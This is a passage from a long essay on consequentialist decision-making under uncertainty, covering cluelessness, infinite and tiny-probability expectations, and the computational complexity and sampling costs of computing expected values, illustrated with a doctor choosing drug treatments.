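Suppose the doctor allows a 1 per cent probability that the partial cure will have some important effect she hasn't thought of, with a value anywhere from −5,000 to 1,000. The treatment's expected value is then between 0.99 × 40 − 50 = −10.4 and 0.99 × 40 + 10 = 49.6, so she can no longer say it is better than leaving her patient untreated.

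In practice she can narrow the range if doctors have used the drug for decades and understand how it works. DiGiovanni uses this point to answer the objection that his argument would leave us clueless in everyday life. He says we can trust our judgement where we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of consistent success in similar situations. He thinks we have neither that understanding nor that record when we try to judge our effects on the whole future.

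DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether an act's unknown effects are good or bad gives us no reason to treat them as exactly symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel in expectation. Discovering a new effect should also change our beliefs about the ones we haven't yet discovered, which would break the symmetry.

Chappell and Mogensen, among others, say that if the argument implies that no act is impartially better than any other, one of its premises must be false. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which act has the better total consequences. That reply is fair when comparing two ways of helping the distant future, but it is harder to accept for the psychopath's doomsday device, where many people will be less confident of any of the premises than they are that the act is worse.

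*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that we can have consequentialist reasons to prefer an act even if its expected value isn't higher under every probability assignment, especially once we take pragmatic considerations into account.

Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In the bottom-up version, we set aside each person for whom it is indeterminate which act is better and add up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, we look for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is determinate. If we bracket future people in the donation example, the nets are worth 60 and the operations 20, so we should buy the nets.

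Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The bottom-up version can also favour an act that turns out worse whatever the facts are. They think bracketing supports helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but withheld the largest award because none had significantly changed their minds. The panel was hardly neutral, since it included DiGiovanni, Mogensen and a co-author of the bracketing proposal.

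### Expectations too large to follow

Even with precise probabilities and a complete list of outcomes, the sum can go wrong. In the St Petersburg gamble, which dates from the eighteenth century, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

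which is infinite. If the prizes are extra days of healthy life, a patient who maximizes expected value should give up any finite number of healthy days to play, although seven times out of eight she would win no more than eight days.

The gamble can also give other acts infinite expected value. The partial cure and a lethal drug might each leave some probability, however small, that someone will later play it. If so, and if nothing infinitely bad is possible, both have infinite expected value and the formula can't rank them.

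In 2004, Harris Nover and Hájek described a variant, the Pasadena game, that has no expected value. The prizes alternate between gains and losses, so the sum is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which is about 0.69. But adding the same terms with two losses after each gain gives about 0.35. Other orders can give any total, and nothing in the game makes one order correct.

We can avoid infinite sums by putting an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Such a limit is plausible for money, because an extra pound means less to a millionaire, but less plausible for lives, since the millionth person saved gains as much as the first.

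Finite values cause a similar problem when the probabilities are tiny. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the probability of getting any extra years is about 2 in 10²².

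Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has at least one of three unwelcome implications. A reckless theory implies that it is better to give up a sure good for a minute probability of something vast. A timid theory implies that, at some point, no extra reward, however enormous, justifies a slightly greater risk. A theory that is neither must deny that if each option in a series is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues for accepting recklessness because he thinks theories that avoid it have worse implications, such as making a choice depend on events in remote times and places that the choice can't affect.

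Expected value with no upper limit is reckless. For a prospectivist this is awkward, because the doctor's case made expected value look like the cautious standard. (Tiny probabilities are also a practical nuisance for anyone who estimates expected values by sampling, since a sample will usually miss them.)

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers an alternative to expected value that gives more weight to bad outcomes. For an act with two possible outcomes, we start with the value of the worse one and add the possible gain, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting it:

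worse value + r(p) × (better value − worse value)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². In the doctor's case, each gamble is then worth −100 + 0.25 × 150 = −62.5 instead of −25, while the partial cure is still worth 40. The doctor should then take a gamble only if its probability of curing is above about 0.97, compared with about 0.93 under expected value. So a drug with a 95 per cent probability of curing is worth giving under expected value but not under the cautious rule, although both use the same evidence and values.

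The cautious function also reduces the value of the St Petersburg gamble to 3. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, the value is infinite again.

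## How much computation does an exact expected value take?

Suppose a machine has a complete list of outcomes, with a precise probability and a finite value for each. It no longer faces the problems of unknown outcomes, vague evidence and infinite sums, but it still has to calculate the expected values. Feldman judged how hard this is by counting the facts it requires, whereas computer scientists measure how quickly the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger.

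### How fast the steps grow

A hospital computer might check each drug on a list once, every pair of drugs, or every combination. The last column of the table is based on a rate of a billion combinations a second.

| Drugs | Pairs | Combinations | Time for all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,823 | 1 second |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
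| 60 | 1,770 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 70 | 2,415 | about 10²¹ | 37,000 years |

Each extra drug doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more drugs in the same time. For this reason, computer scientists call a problem tractable only if some method solves it in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They sort problems into classes, of which four matter most here:

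- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer.
- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are.
- PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

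One problem in NP is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The example comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Given 300 names, a computer can confirm that they qualify by checking 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

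A problem is "hard" for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, but it needs little memory, because the computer can try one candidate after another and keep a tally. Most researchers believe P and NP differ, so they treat NP-hard problems as intractable.

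### Acts and combinations of acts

Choosing the best act from a list with known values is easy. The machine checks each value once and stores the best so far, so twice as many acts take twice as long. The doctor's case is hardly more difficult, since four acts and two possible states require eight multiplications.

Suppose a patient can take any combination of 30 drugs. If the drugs' values add up, the machine can consider each drug separately and keep those that have a positive value. But two drugs that are safe separately may be lethal together. If we can't infer anything about one combination's value from another's, the machine has to look up all 1,073,741,823 of them, since any combination it skipped might be the best. If the order in which the patient takes the drugs also matters, even ten drugs give 9,864,100 possible sequences, compared with 1,023 combinations.

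There is usually some pattern to exploit, but it may not make the problem tractable. For example, the hospital might have a short list of the pairs of drugs that clash, with every other pair safe. Finding the largest set of drugs that are all safe with each other is still the Facebook problem, with drugs instead of users.

None of this depends on uncertainty. An objectivist who knew exactly what every combination would do would face the same search.

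### Plans whose results are certain

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied how hard it is to judge a plan when nothing is uncertain. In their model, a machine knows the starting state and exactly how each action changes it. Numbers represent how good or bad the various facts and actions are. To find out where a plan leads, the machine simply follows it through step by step. The difficulty of judging the plan then depends on the moral principle:

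- A deontological principle permits the plan if none of its actions is bad in itself. Checking this takes time proportional to the length of the plan.
- A do-no-harm principle forbids the plan if it ends in some harm that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of the actions. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets that the agent might leave out, and the problem is co-NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a demonstration that the plan fails, but probably can't always find one quickly.
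- The utilitarian principle permits the plan only if no reachable state is better than the one it leads to. This problem is PSPACE-complete.

Their proof of the last result starts with any planning problem and adds two prizes, each worth 1. One is easy to get, and the other is available only to someone who has reached the original goal. A plan that collects only the easy prize is right if and only if the original goal is out of reach. So a machine that could always judge such plans quickly could also solve every planning problem quickly.

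This is utilitarianism in Moore's form, because it judges a plan by what it actually achieves. A machine can easily compare how much good two given plans do by simulating each once, but to establish that one of them is right, it has to show that no other plan would do more good, which is hard. This is a practical reason for a machine to rank acts as better or worse, as Chappell does.

An earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), found consequentialism and deontology equally complex, and hedonism less complex than either. Its results differ from those of Lindner and colleagues at least partly because deontology can be formalized in more than one way. Lindner and colleagues give the machine a list of bad actions. A machine that had to work out which actions are bad from a principle like Kant's, by determining what would happen if everyone acted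 in the same way, would need much more computation.

### One simulation or a sum over states

Suppose that whether a new drug cures John (50) or kills him (−100) depends on three genes. It cures him if he has gene A or gene B, provided that he also either lacks A or has C. The doctor thinks he is as likely as not to have each gene, independently of the others. There are eight possible combinations of genes:

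- If John has A, he also needs C, and B makes no difference. The drug cures him in two cases out of four.
- If he lacks A, he needs B, and C makes no difference. Again the drug cures him in two cases out of four.

The drug therefore cures John in four of the eight combinations, and its expected value is −25, the same as that of each gamble in the original case. But if a laboratory has already identified John's genes, the doctor can ignore the other seven combinations. She applies the rule to three facts and learns whether the drug cures him, which gives her its actual value.

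Now suppose that the rule involves 30 genes. If the doctor knows which ones John has, a computer can still apply the rule almost instantly. If she doesn't, there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible states of the patient. Let N be the number of states in which the drug cures. Its expected value is

150 × N / 2³⁰ − 100

So anyone who knows the exact expected value can work out N. N is the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula, and counting these is the standard example of a #P-complete problem. A fast general method for calculating exact expected values from rules like this would therefore give us a fast method for every problem in #P.

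The doctor may only need to know whether N is more than 14/15 of the total, or about 1,002 million, because the drug is then better than the partial cure. Questions about whether a count exceeds a threshold belong to a class called PP, which is closely related to #P. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows that evaluating a plan is PP-complete when a few variables and rules describe the situation and the agent's actions have uncertain results.

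Their example is an agent building a sandcastle. It first digs a moat, which works half the time. Its attempt to build the castle then succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. A computer can simulate the plan once by generating a random result for the moat and another for the castle. To find the plan's probability of success, it has to add up both branches, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. As the plan and the number of variables grow, one simulation still takes little computation, but the number of branches can double at every step. The same gap exists outside planning. According to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, there are (on reasonable assumptions) probability distributions that a computer can sample quickly but whose probabilities it can't compute efficiently.

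The table compares planning with and without uncertainty. In both columns, a set of yes-or-no variables describes the situation. In the second column, the agent can always see which state it is in.

| | Known start, certain results | Uncertain results |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this fixed sequence of actions? | polynomial time | PP-complete |
| Is any short sequence good enough? | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
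| Is any plan at all good enough? | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

NP^PP contains the problems a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP computation. EXP contains the problems it can solve in exponential time, and computer scientists have proved that the hardest of these are not in P. In every row, uncertainty makes the problem harder, or appears to. This partly supports Feldman's claim that expected value is the more daunting of the two to find.

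However, the left-hand column applies only to agents who know the relevant facts. If the doctor doesn't know John's genes, she can't run the one simulation that would give the drug's actual value, and a faster computer won't help. With enough computing power, she can still calculate the expected value from the information she has. Using expected value lets her do without the missing knowledge, but it takes more computation. This is well worth doing when she is choosing between the partial cure and the two gambles, because the extra computation is only a few sums. With 300 genes and a complicated rule, she might be no better off, because the computation could be too large to carry out.

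### Probabilities from a causal network

In the gene example, the doctor also had the probabilities from the start. A machine often has to infer them from what it knows about causes and effects, which it can represent as a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network includes a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. It also includes the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of its direct causes.

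Suppose that a drug has a 0.2 probability of making a patient dizzy. A dizzy patient falls with probability 0.5, and other patients with probability 0.1. A fall causes a fracture with probability 0.3, and patients who don't fall have a 0.01 probability of a fracture. The probabilities of a fall and a fracture are then

- fall: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18
- fracture: 0.18 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0622

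If a fracture has a value of −50, the risk lowers the drug's expected value by about 3. Because dizziness affects fractures only through falls, the machine can ignore dizziness once it has the probability of a fall, so it doesn't need to list all eight combinations of dizziness, falls and fractures. For a chain of 30 variables, it would need 29 short calculations like these instead of a list of more than a billion states. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, describes a general version of this method called variable elimination, which works through a network one variable at a time.

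The method works less well when many variables depend on many others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Dan Roth reduced calculating degrees of belief to counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. He later published a proof that exact inference is #P-complete.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, show how a Bayesian network can represent a puzzle. The network has a variable for each unknown, with all its values equally likely, and a variable for each constraint, which is true exactly when the unknowns satisfy it. Further variables combine the constraints into a final variable that is true exactly when every constraint holds. The probability that this final variable is true is above zero if and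 only if the puzzle has a solution. So it can be hard even to find out whether an outcome is possible, let alone how likely it is.

These results are about networks in general. If a network is a tree and each variable has only a few direct causes, inference takes polynomial time. More generally, the time depends on the network's "treewidth", which measures how far it is from being a tree. For networks with the same low treewidth, the time grows only in proportion to their size. Kwisthout and colleagues prove that a method can be fast on arbitrary networks only if their treewidth is low, assuming that a standard logic problem called 3SAT takes exponential time. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. Even if 3SAT does take exponential time, some networks with high treewidth may have other features that a machine can exploit to speed up inference.

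People who build these networks therefore try to give each variable few direct causes. This risks leaving out a cause that matters. A hospital could speed up its calculations by assuming that two drugs never interact, but the resulting expected values would be wrong for any patient who took both and reacted badly.

### Choices over time

A doctor treating a long illness chooses a treatment every week. If she always knows her patient's exact condition, a machine can plan the treatments by working backwards. It finds the best treatment for each possible condition in the last week, uses the resulting values to find the best treatments for the week before, and so on. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, observed that methods like this take polynomial time. With 1,000 possible conditions, ten treatments and 100 weeks, the machine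 does about a billion multiplications.

That result assumes someone has listed all the conditions. If 30 yes-or-no variables describe the patient, the list has 1,073,741,824 entries. If each condition might lead to any other, planning a single week takes more than 10¹⁹ multiplications, or about 365 years at a billion per second. The method is still polynomial in the number of conditions, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, by Mundhenk and colleagues (2000), proves that when the description of the situation is very compact, no method can find the best policy in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

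Usually the doctor sees only symptoms and test results, so she has to rely on a belief state, which assigns a probability to each condition her patient might have, and plan for every series of results she might see. Suppose that each day for five days she gives one of three treatments and then sees whether a test is positive or negative. Her plan must include one treatment for the first day, two for the second (one for each possible result of the first test), four for the third (one for each possible pair of results), and so on. That makes 31 choices among three treatments, so there are 3³¹, or about 618 trillion, possible plans.

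Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan in such situations is PSPACE-complete, even with a list of all the conditions and a limited number of steps. They also showed that there is probably no efficient way to carry out the best plan from day to day, however much calculation the machine does in advance. If the doctor observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete, because her plan is just a sequence of treatments. So extra information can make the best plan harder to find, even though it never makes that plan worse. Calculating the expected value of a plan she already has may also be hard, even if she can describe the plan briefly. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this problem is PP-complete.

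If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem may have no general solution. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that when an agent has only partial information, it is undecidable whether any plan has a value above a given threshold, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. This is awkward for consequentialists, who don't usually set a time limit on which consequences count.

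### What the results depend on

Many of these results establish intractability only if P differs from NP or from PSPACE. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, explains that whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971, and that mathematicians have proved that three families of techniques can't settle it. In November 2026, a design company set AI agents to work on the problem in public, and after about twenty hours they had 457 computer-checked intermediate results but no answer. According to Computational Complexity, the question is the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, and AI probably won't answer it soon.

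There has been more progress on sums. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about a quantity called the permanent. Suppose a square table has a row for each patient and a column for each kidney donor, with a 1 wherever the two are compatible and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give every patient a different compatible donor. The proofs show that any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs a number of operations to calculate the permanent that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Calculating the permanent is #P-hard, and calculating an exact expected value can be too, so this supports the view that there is no general shortcut for either. But it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because computers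 can do more than add and multiply.

Even if P and NP differ, the results about planning and inference are worst-case results, which show only that no fast method works for every problem of a certain kind. The problems a hospital faces may be among the easy ones. Its causal networks may be nearly trees, or a few facts about the patient may matter much more than all the others. A small problem, such as the doctor's case, can be easy to solve even if it belongs to a hard class. Conversely, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless even when n is 2. The results described here are also mostly about exact answers. A machine might need only approximate ones, although there are hardness results for approximation too.

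These results also don't show that people are better than machines at calculating expected values. A doctor who considers 30 genes in her head faces as many combinations as a computer does. If she chooses well anyway, she must be using some feature of the problem that makes it easier, or settling for a rough answer, and a computer might do the same.

### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

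Some writers think machines face a more basic obstacle than lack of time. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from this that machines can't be moral agents, because they can't determine in advance whether they will find a solution to a problem or search forever.

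That doesn't follow. Turing's theorem shows that no single checker can correctly determine whether every program will stop, but we can often prove that a particular program will. A hospital program that recommends the best plan it has found after one minute will always produce a recommendation. People can't always tell in advance whether they will reach a decision either.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make a more careful argument in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written software to control a railway switch, and a robot with access to the full code must decide whether to release her from custody. It should release her if the software will never send a train onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody otherwise. Englert and colleagues prove that no program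 can make the right decision about all such software, even if the software always finishes quickly, because the robot has to consider every possible input. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, and they admit that such cases may be rare and artificial.

The robot is in much the same position as Littlejohn's doctor with the question about widgets. Its evidence settles the answer, but it may be unable to work it out. If what the robot ought to do depends only on what it can work out, it can weigh the risk of sabotage against the harm of holding an innocent person. It may also be able to avoid the problem. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the makers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. If the engineer had to supply such a proof, the robot would only have to check it, which a program can always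 finish doing.

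## How far do sampling and approximation reduce the cost?

The doctor should give the partial cure whether a gamble's expected value is −25 or −24.9, so a program that advises her can estimate that value instead of calculating it exactly. This can save an enormous amount of computation.

The usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to simulate an act many times using random numbers and average the values of the results. For the drug whose effect depends on 30 genes, the program creates an imaginary patient by tossing a virtual coin for each gene, applies the rule, records 50 for a cure or −100 for a death, and repeats the process with a new patient. It may examine only a few thousand of the 1,073,741,824 possibilities, but because it picks them at random, their average value is probably close to the average for all of them.

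In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding published a bound that tells us how many simulations, or draws, are enough. If every value lies between a and b, the probability that the average of n independent draws is wrong by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. For values between −100 and 100 and an error of 5, this comes to 2 × exp(−n/800), which falls to 0.05 when n is about 2,951.1. So 2,952 draws give an error of at most 5 with 95 per cent confidence. The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear in the formula. With 300 genes each draw would take longer, but 2,952 draws would still be enough.

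Choosing between the partial cure and one of the gambles takes far fewer draws, because the program only has to find out which is better. The average of five draws from the gamble can exceed the partial cure's 40 only if all five are cures, which happens one time in 32, so five draws give more than 95 per cent confidence. The program needs more draws when the options are closer in value, but a wrong choice then loses less. If the gamble had a 0.9 chance of curing and so was worth 35, Hoeffding's bound would require 1,349 draws, but the wrong choice would lose only 5 in expected value.

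High precision takes many draws, since halving the error requires four times as many. To find the exact number of gene combinations in which the drug cures, Hoeffding's bound would require more than 10¹⁸ draws, so checking every combination would be quicker. Sampling also doesn't reduce the number of acts the program must evaluate. For all the estimates to be within 5 with 95 per cent confidence, the program needs 4,794 draws for each of 10 acts and 8,478 for each of 1,000. The number per act grows slowly, but a program choosing among all the combinations of 30 drugs would still have to sample each of a billion acts.

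### Evidence makes sampling harder

These draws come from a model of what a drug does to patients in general, but prospectivists need probabilities given the evidence about a particular patient. The simplest way to estimate them is rejection sampling, in which the program simulates as before but throws away every run that conflicts with what the doctor has observed.

The drug in the earlier example makes a fifth of patients dizzy, and some of them fall and break a bone. Suppose a patient who takes it has a fracture, and the doctor wants to know how likely it is that the drug made her dizzy. The probability that a patient becomes dizzy and has a fracture is 0.031, and the probability of a fracture is 0.0622, so the probability that she became dizzy is 0.031/0.0622, or about one half. Rejection sampling keeps only the runs with a fracture, about one in 16, so the program needs about 47,000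 runs to get 2,952 it can use.

A computer can easily do that many. But suppose the doctor has the results of 30 independent tests, each with two equally likely results. On average, only one run in 1,073,741,824 will match them all, so getting 2,952 usable runs takes more than three trillion runs in total. The program therefore takes longer to work out what the doctor's evidence supports as she learns more about her patient.

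A better method might waste fewer runs, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error below one half on every network when estimating a probability given evidence, even a single piece of evidence. This is a low standard, because a program that always answered "one half" would never be wrong by more than one half. Kwisthout surveys the results in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

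The puzzle network from the discussion of exact inference shows why this is so hard. Its final variable is true exactly when all the constraints hold. Suppose the puzzle has a solution, and we want to estimate the probability that the first unknown is true, given that the final variable is true, with an error below one half.

1. If the estimate is one half or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution makes the first unknown true.
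2. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below one, so some solution makes it false.
3. Fix the first unknown accordingly and ask about the second, and so on. After 30 questions, the puzzle is solved.

So even a very rough approximation, if it always worked, would let a computer solve puzzles that probably have no fast solution.

A consequentialist who used chances instead of evidence would only have to simulate forwards from the patient's exact condition, but the doctor doesn't know what that is.

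Kwisthout also identifies cases that stay easy. In the table, "easy" means that random sampling takes polynomial time once we fix the size of the error and the features named in the row:

| What the program estimates | Error within a fixed amount | Error within a fixed percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A probability before any evidence | easy | hard |
| A probability given evidence, in general | hard | hard |
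| The same, if the evidence is not too improbable | easy | unsettled |
| The same, with few observations and no extreme probabilities | easy | easy |

The last row comes from *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997). Dagum and Luby noted that the hardness result applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Puzzle networks are an example, because their constraints are certain to hold or certain to fail. Many medical facts are less clear-cut, but the last row still doesn't cover a patient with 30 test results, because that is too many observations.

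Later work has found more hard cases. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* argues that several popular ways of loosening the problem don't really make inference more efficient in theory. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) suggests that having few variables may not help if each can take many values, at least when the task is to decide whether a probability exceeds an exact threshold.

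In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) uses results about inference and planning to conclude that "perfect moral machines are impossible". That conclusion is fair if a perfect machine must solve every possible problem in a reasonable time, but the results behind it are also worst-case.

### Disasters that the draws miss

Sampling is also unreliable when an outcome is very rare and very bad. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu consider choices such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet. They suppose a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units of value, and that no other possible outcome matters much. The risk lowers the expected value by 1,000 units, but 2,952 draws will miss the loss 99.7 per cent of the time. Even a 50 per cent chance of seeing it requires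 almost 700,000 draws.

If the disaster does appear once in 2,952 draws, the average is about −339,000. So the estimate is either close to zero or hundreds of times too low, and never close to −1,000. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's bound, which depends on the range of possible values. With a range of a billion, the bound requires about seven trillion draws to get within 500.

Percentage error would be a better standard for small probabilities, but the smaller the probability, the more draws it takes to estimate it to within, say, 10 per cent. If the probability is zero, no number of draws is enough. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the required number is finite.

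Importance sampling is a partial remedy. The program simulates important outcomes more often than they would really occur, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a new drug cures the rash (worth 50) but kills one patient in 50,000, and a death counts as −1,000,000. The drug's expected value is about 50 − 20 = 30, so the partial cure is better. But with ordinary sampling, 2,952 draws will include no deaths 94 per cent of the time, and the program will then recommend the new drug.

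The program can instead simulate a death in half the runs. This makes deaths 25,000 times too common, so the program divides the value of each death by 25,000, which gives −40. Cures become about half as common as they should be, so it doubles their value to 100. The average of −40 and 100 is 30, which is the correct expected value. Because the values now range only from −40 to 100, 294 runs are enough, by Hoeffding's bound, to be 95 per cent confident of choosing the partial cure.

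This works because the program already had the probability that the drug would kill. If the drug killed only patients with some rare combination of 30 genes, the program would first have to find the combination, which can be as hard as the original problem. Lieder and colleagues show that the ideal method simulates each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its value is from the expected value. But the expected value is what the program is meant to estimate, so they suggest substituting the average result of similar past decisions.

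Lieder and colleagues think people do something like this, which would explain why shocking events come to mind so easily. In one of their experiments, participants estimated how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. Their overestimates were larger for more extreme events, and they overestimated murder by a factor of 159. Lieder and colleagues argue that such a bias can improve choices. In their version of Russian roulette, where death counts as −1 billion and survival as 1, a single biased draw will almost certainly be a death. That draw makes the game look about six times worse than it is, but the player rightly declines. The same bias could make someone refuse a risk worth taking, such as an operation that usually saves the patient's life but occasionally kills.

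Ordinary sampling can miss enormous losses that have tiny probabilities, so anyone who thinks such losses should count in full cannot rely on it. Whether they should count in full is still an open question, but their absence from a sample is not a good enough reason to discount them.

### Looking several steps ahead

So far each simulation has evaluated a single choice. A doctor who treats a patient every week wants to know which treatment to give now, and that depends on what she will do later. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, describe a method that needs only a simulator:

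1. From the patient's present condition, try each treatment several times and record the conditions that result.
2. From each of those conditions, try every treatment several times again, and continue to a chosen depth.
3. Work backwards. Average over the results of each treatment, and at each point keep the value of the best one.

The number of simulator calls doesn't depend on how many conditions are possible, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. But the number grows exponentially with each step ahead. With 10 treatments and 100 draws for each, one condition leads to 1,000 more, so looking five steps ahead takes about 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ calls. At a billion calls a second, that would take nearly 12 days, and looking six steps ahead would take about 32 years.

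The method's formal guarantee requires even more computation. Suppose there are 10 acts, each step adds or subtracts at most 1, and each step counts for a tenth less than the one before, so that no plan is worth more than 10. The formula in the proof then requires more than 10⁹⁰⁰ calls to come within 1 of the best plan's value. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer draws at later steps, which matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, but this example would still require more than 10⁴⁵⁰ calls.

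They also suggest merging branches that reach the same condition. If each treatment has only one possible result, merging cuts the example with 10 treatments and five steps from 10¹⁵ calls to around 100,000. However, no shortcut works in every case. Kearns and colleagues imagine a tree in which each step offers two choices and a prize lies at the end of one randomly chosen branch. A planner that can only run simulations has to search through the branches, and their number doubles with every step.

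The method also relies on discounting distant rewards, which lets the program stop at some depth without losing much. Many consequentialists think a person's suffering matters just as much if it happens later, so they would need another reason to stop.

Comparing a few complete plans takes much less computation. Suppose a hospital has 100 treatment protocols, each of which specifies what to do after every test result for five weeks. Each simulated run follows a single path, because the protocol fixes every choice. If the total value of a course of treatment lies between −100 and 100, 6,636 runs of each protocol will put all 100 estimates within 5 of the true values with 95 per cent confidence. That takes about 3.3 million simulated weeks. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* shows that this approach can work even when there are infinitely many possible states and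 the agent has only partial information, provided that the set of strategies is not too complex. However, the best of the 100 protocols may be much worse than the best possible plan.

### Are a few draws enough?

Vul, Goodman and colleagues argue in *One and Done?* (2014) that people often do well to decide after imagining only one or a few possibilities. They consider choices between two acts, exactly one of which is right, and assume at first that the probability that a given act is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who guesses is right half the time. Deciding from one sample drawn from the correct probabilities raises this to about 67 per cent, and three samples raise it to 70. Knowing the probabilities exactly would raise it only to 75 per cent, so the first sample brings most of the improvement.

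Thinking also takes time. Suppose you have 100 seconds, and each choice and each draw takes one second. You can guess 100 times and expect to be right 50 times, or take one draw before each choice and make only 50 choices. If mistakes carry no penalty, guessing is better. Vul and colleagues also reanalysed 25 experiments and found signs that people take more draws when the stakes are higher.

The doctor's mistakes do cost something, and far more than a success gains. The table shows what happens if a program compares the partial cure with one gamble by averaging a few draws:

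| Draws | Probability of recommending the gamble | Expected value of relying on the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31.9 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 38.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 39.9 |

One draw is a poor basis for the choice. Ten are nearly as good as an exact calculation, but only because the gamble kills so often that ten draws will almost certainly include a death. Ten draws would be nearly useless for the drug that kills one patient in 50,000, because they would almost never include a death.

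The argument also assumes that people can sample from the probabilities given their evidence, which Dagum and Luby showed to be hard in general. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, raise this objection to earlier work by Vul and colleagues. They don't deny that a few samples can be enough in some situations, but they ask researchers to say what makes those situations easy and to show that real situations share those features. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone selling a program to a hospital.

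### When a small error leads to a bad choice

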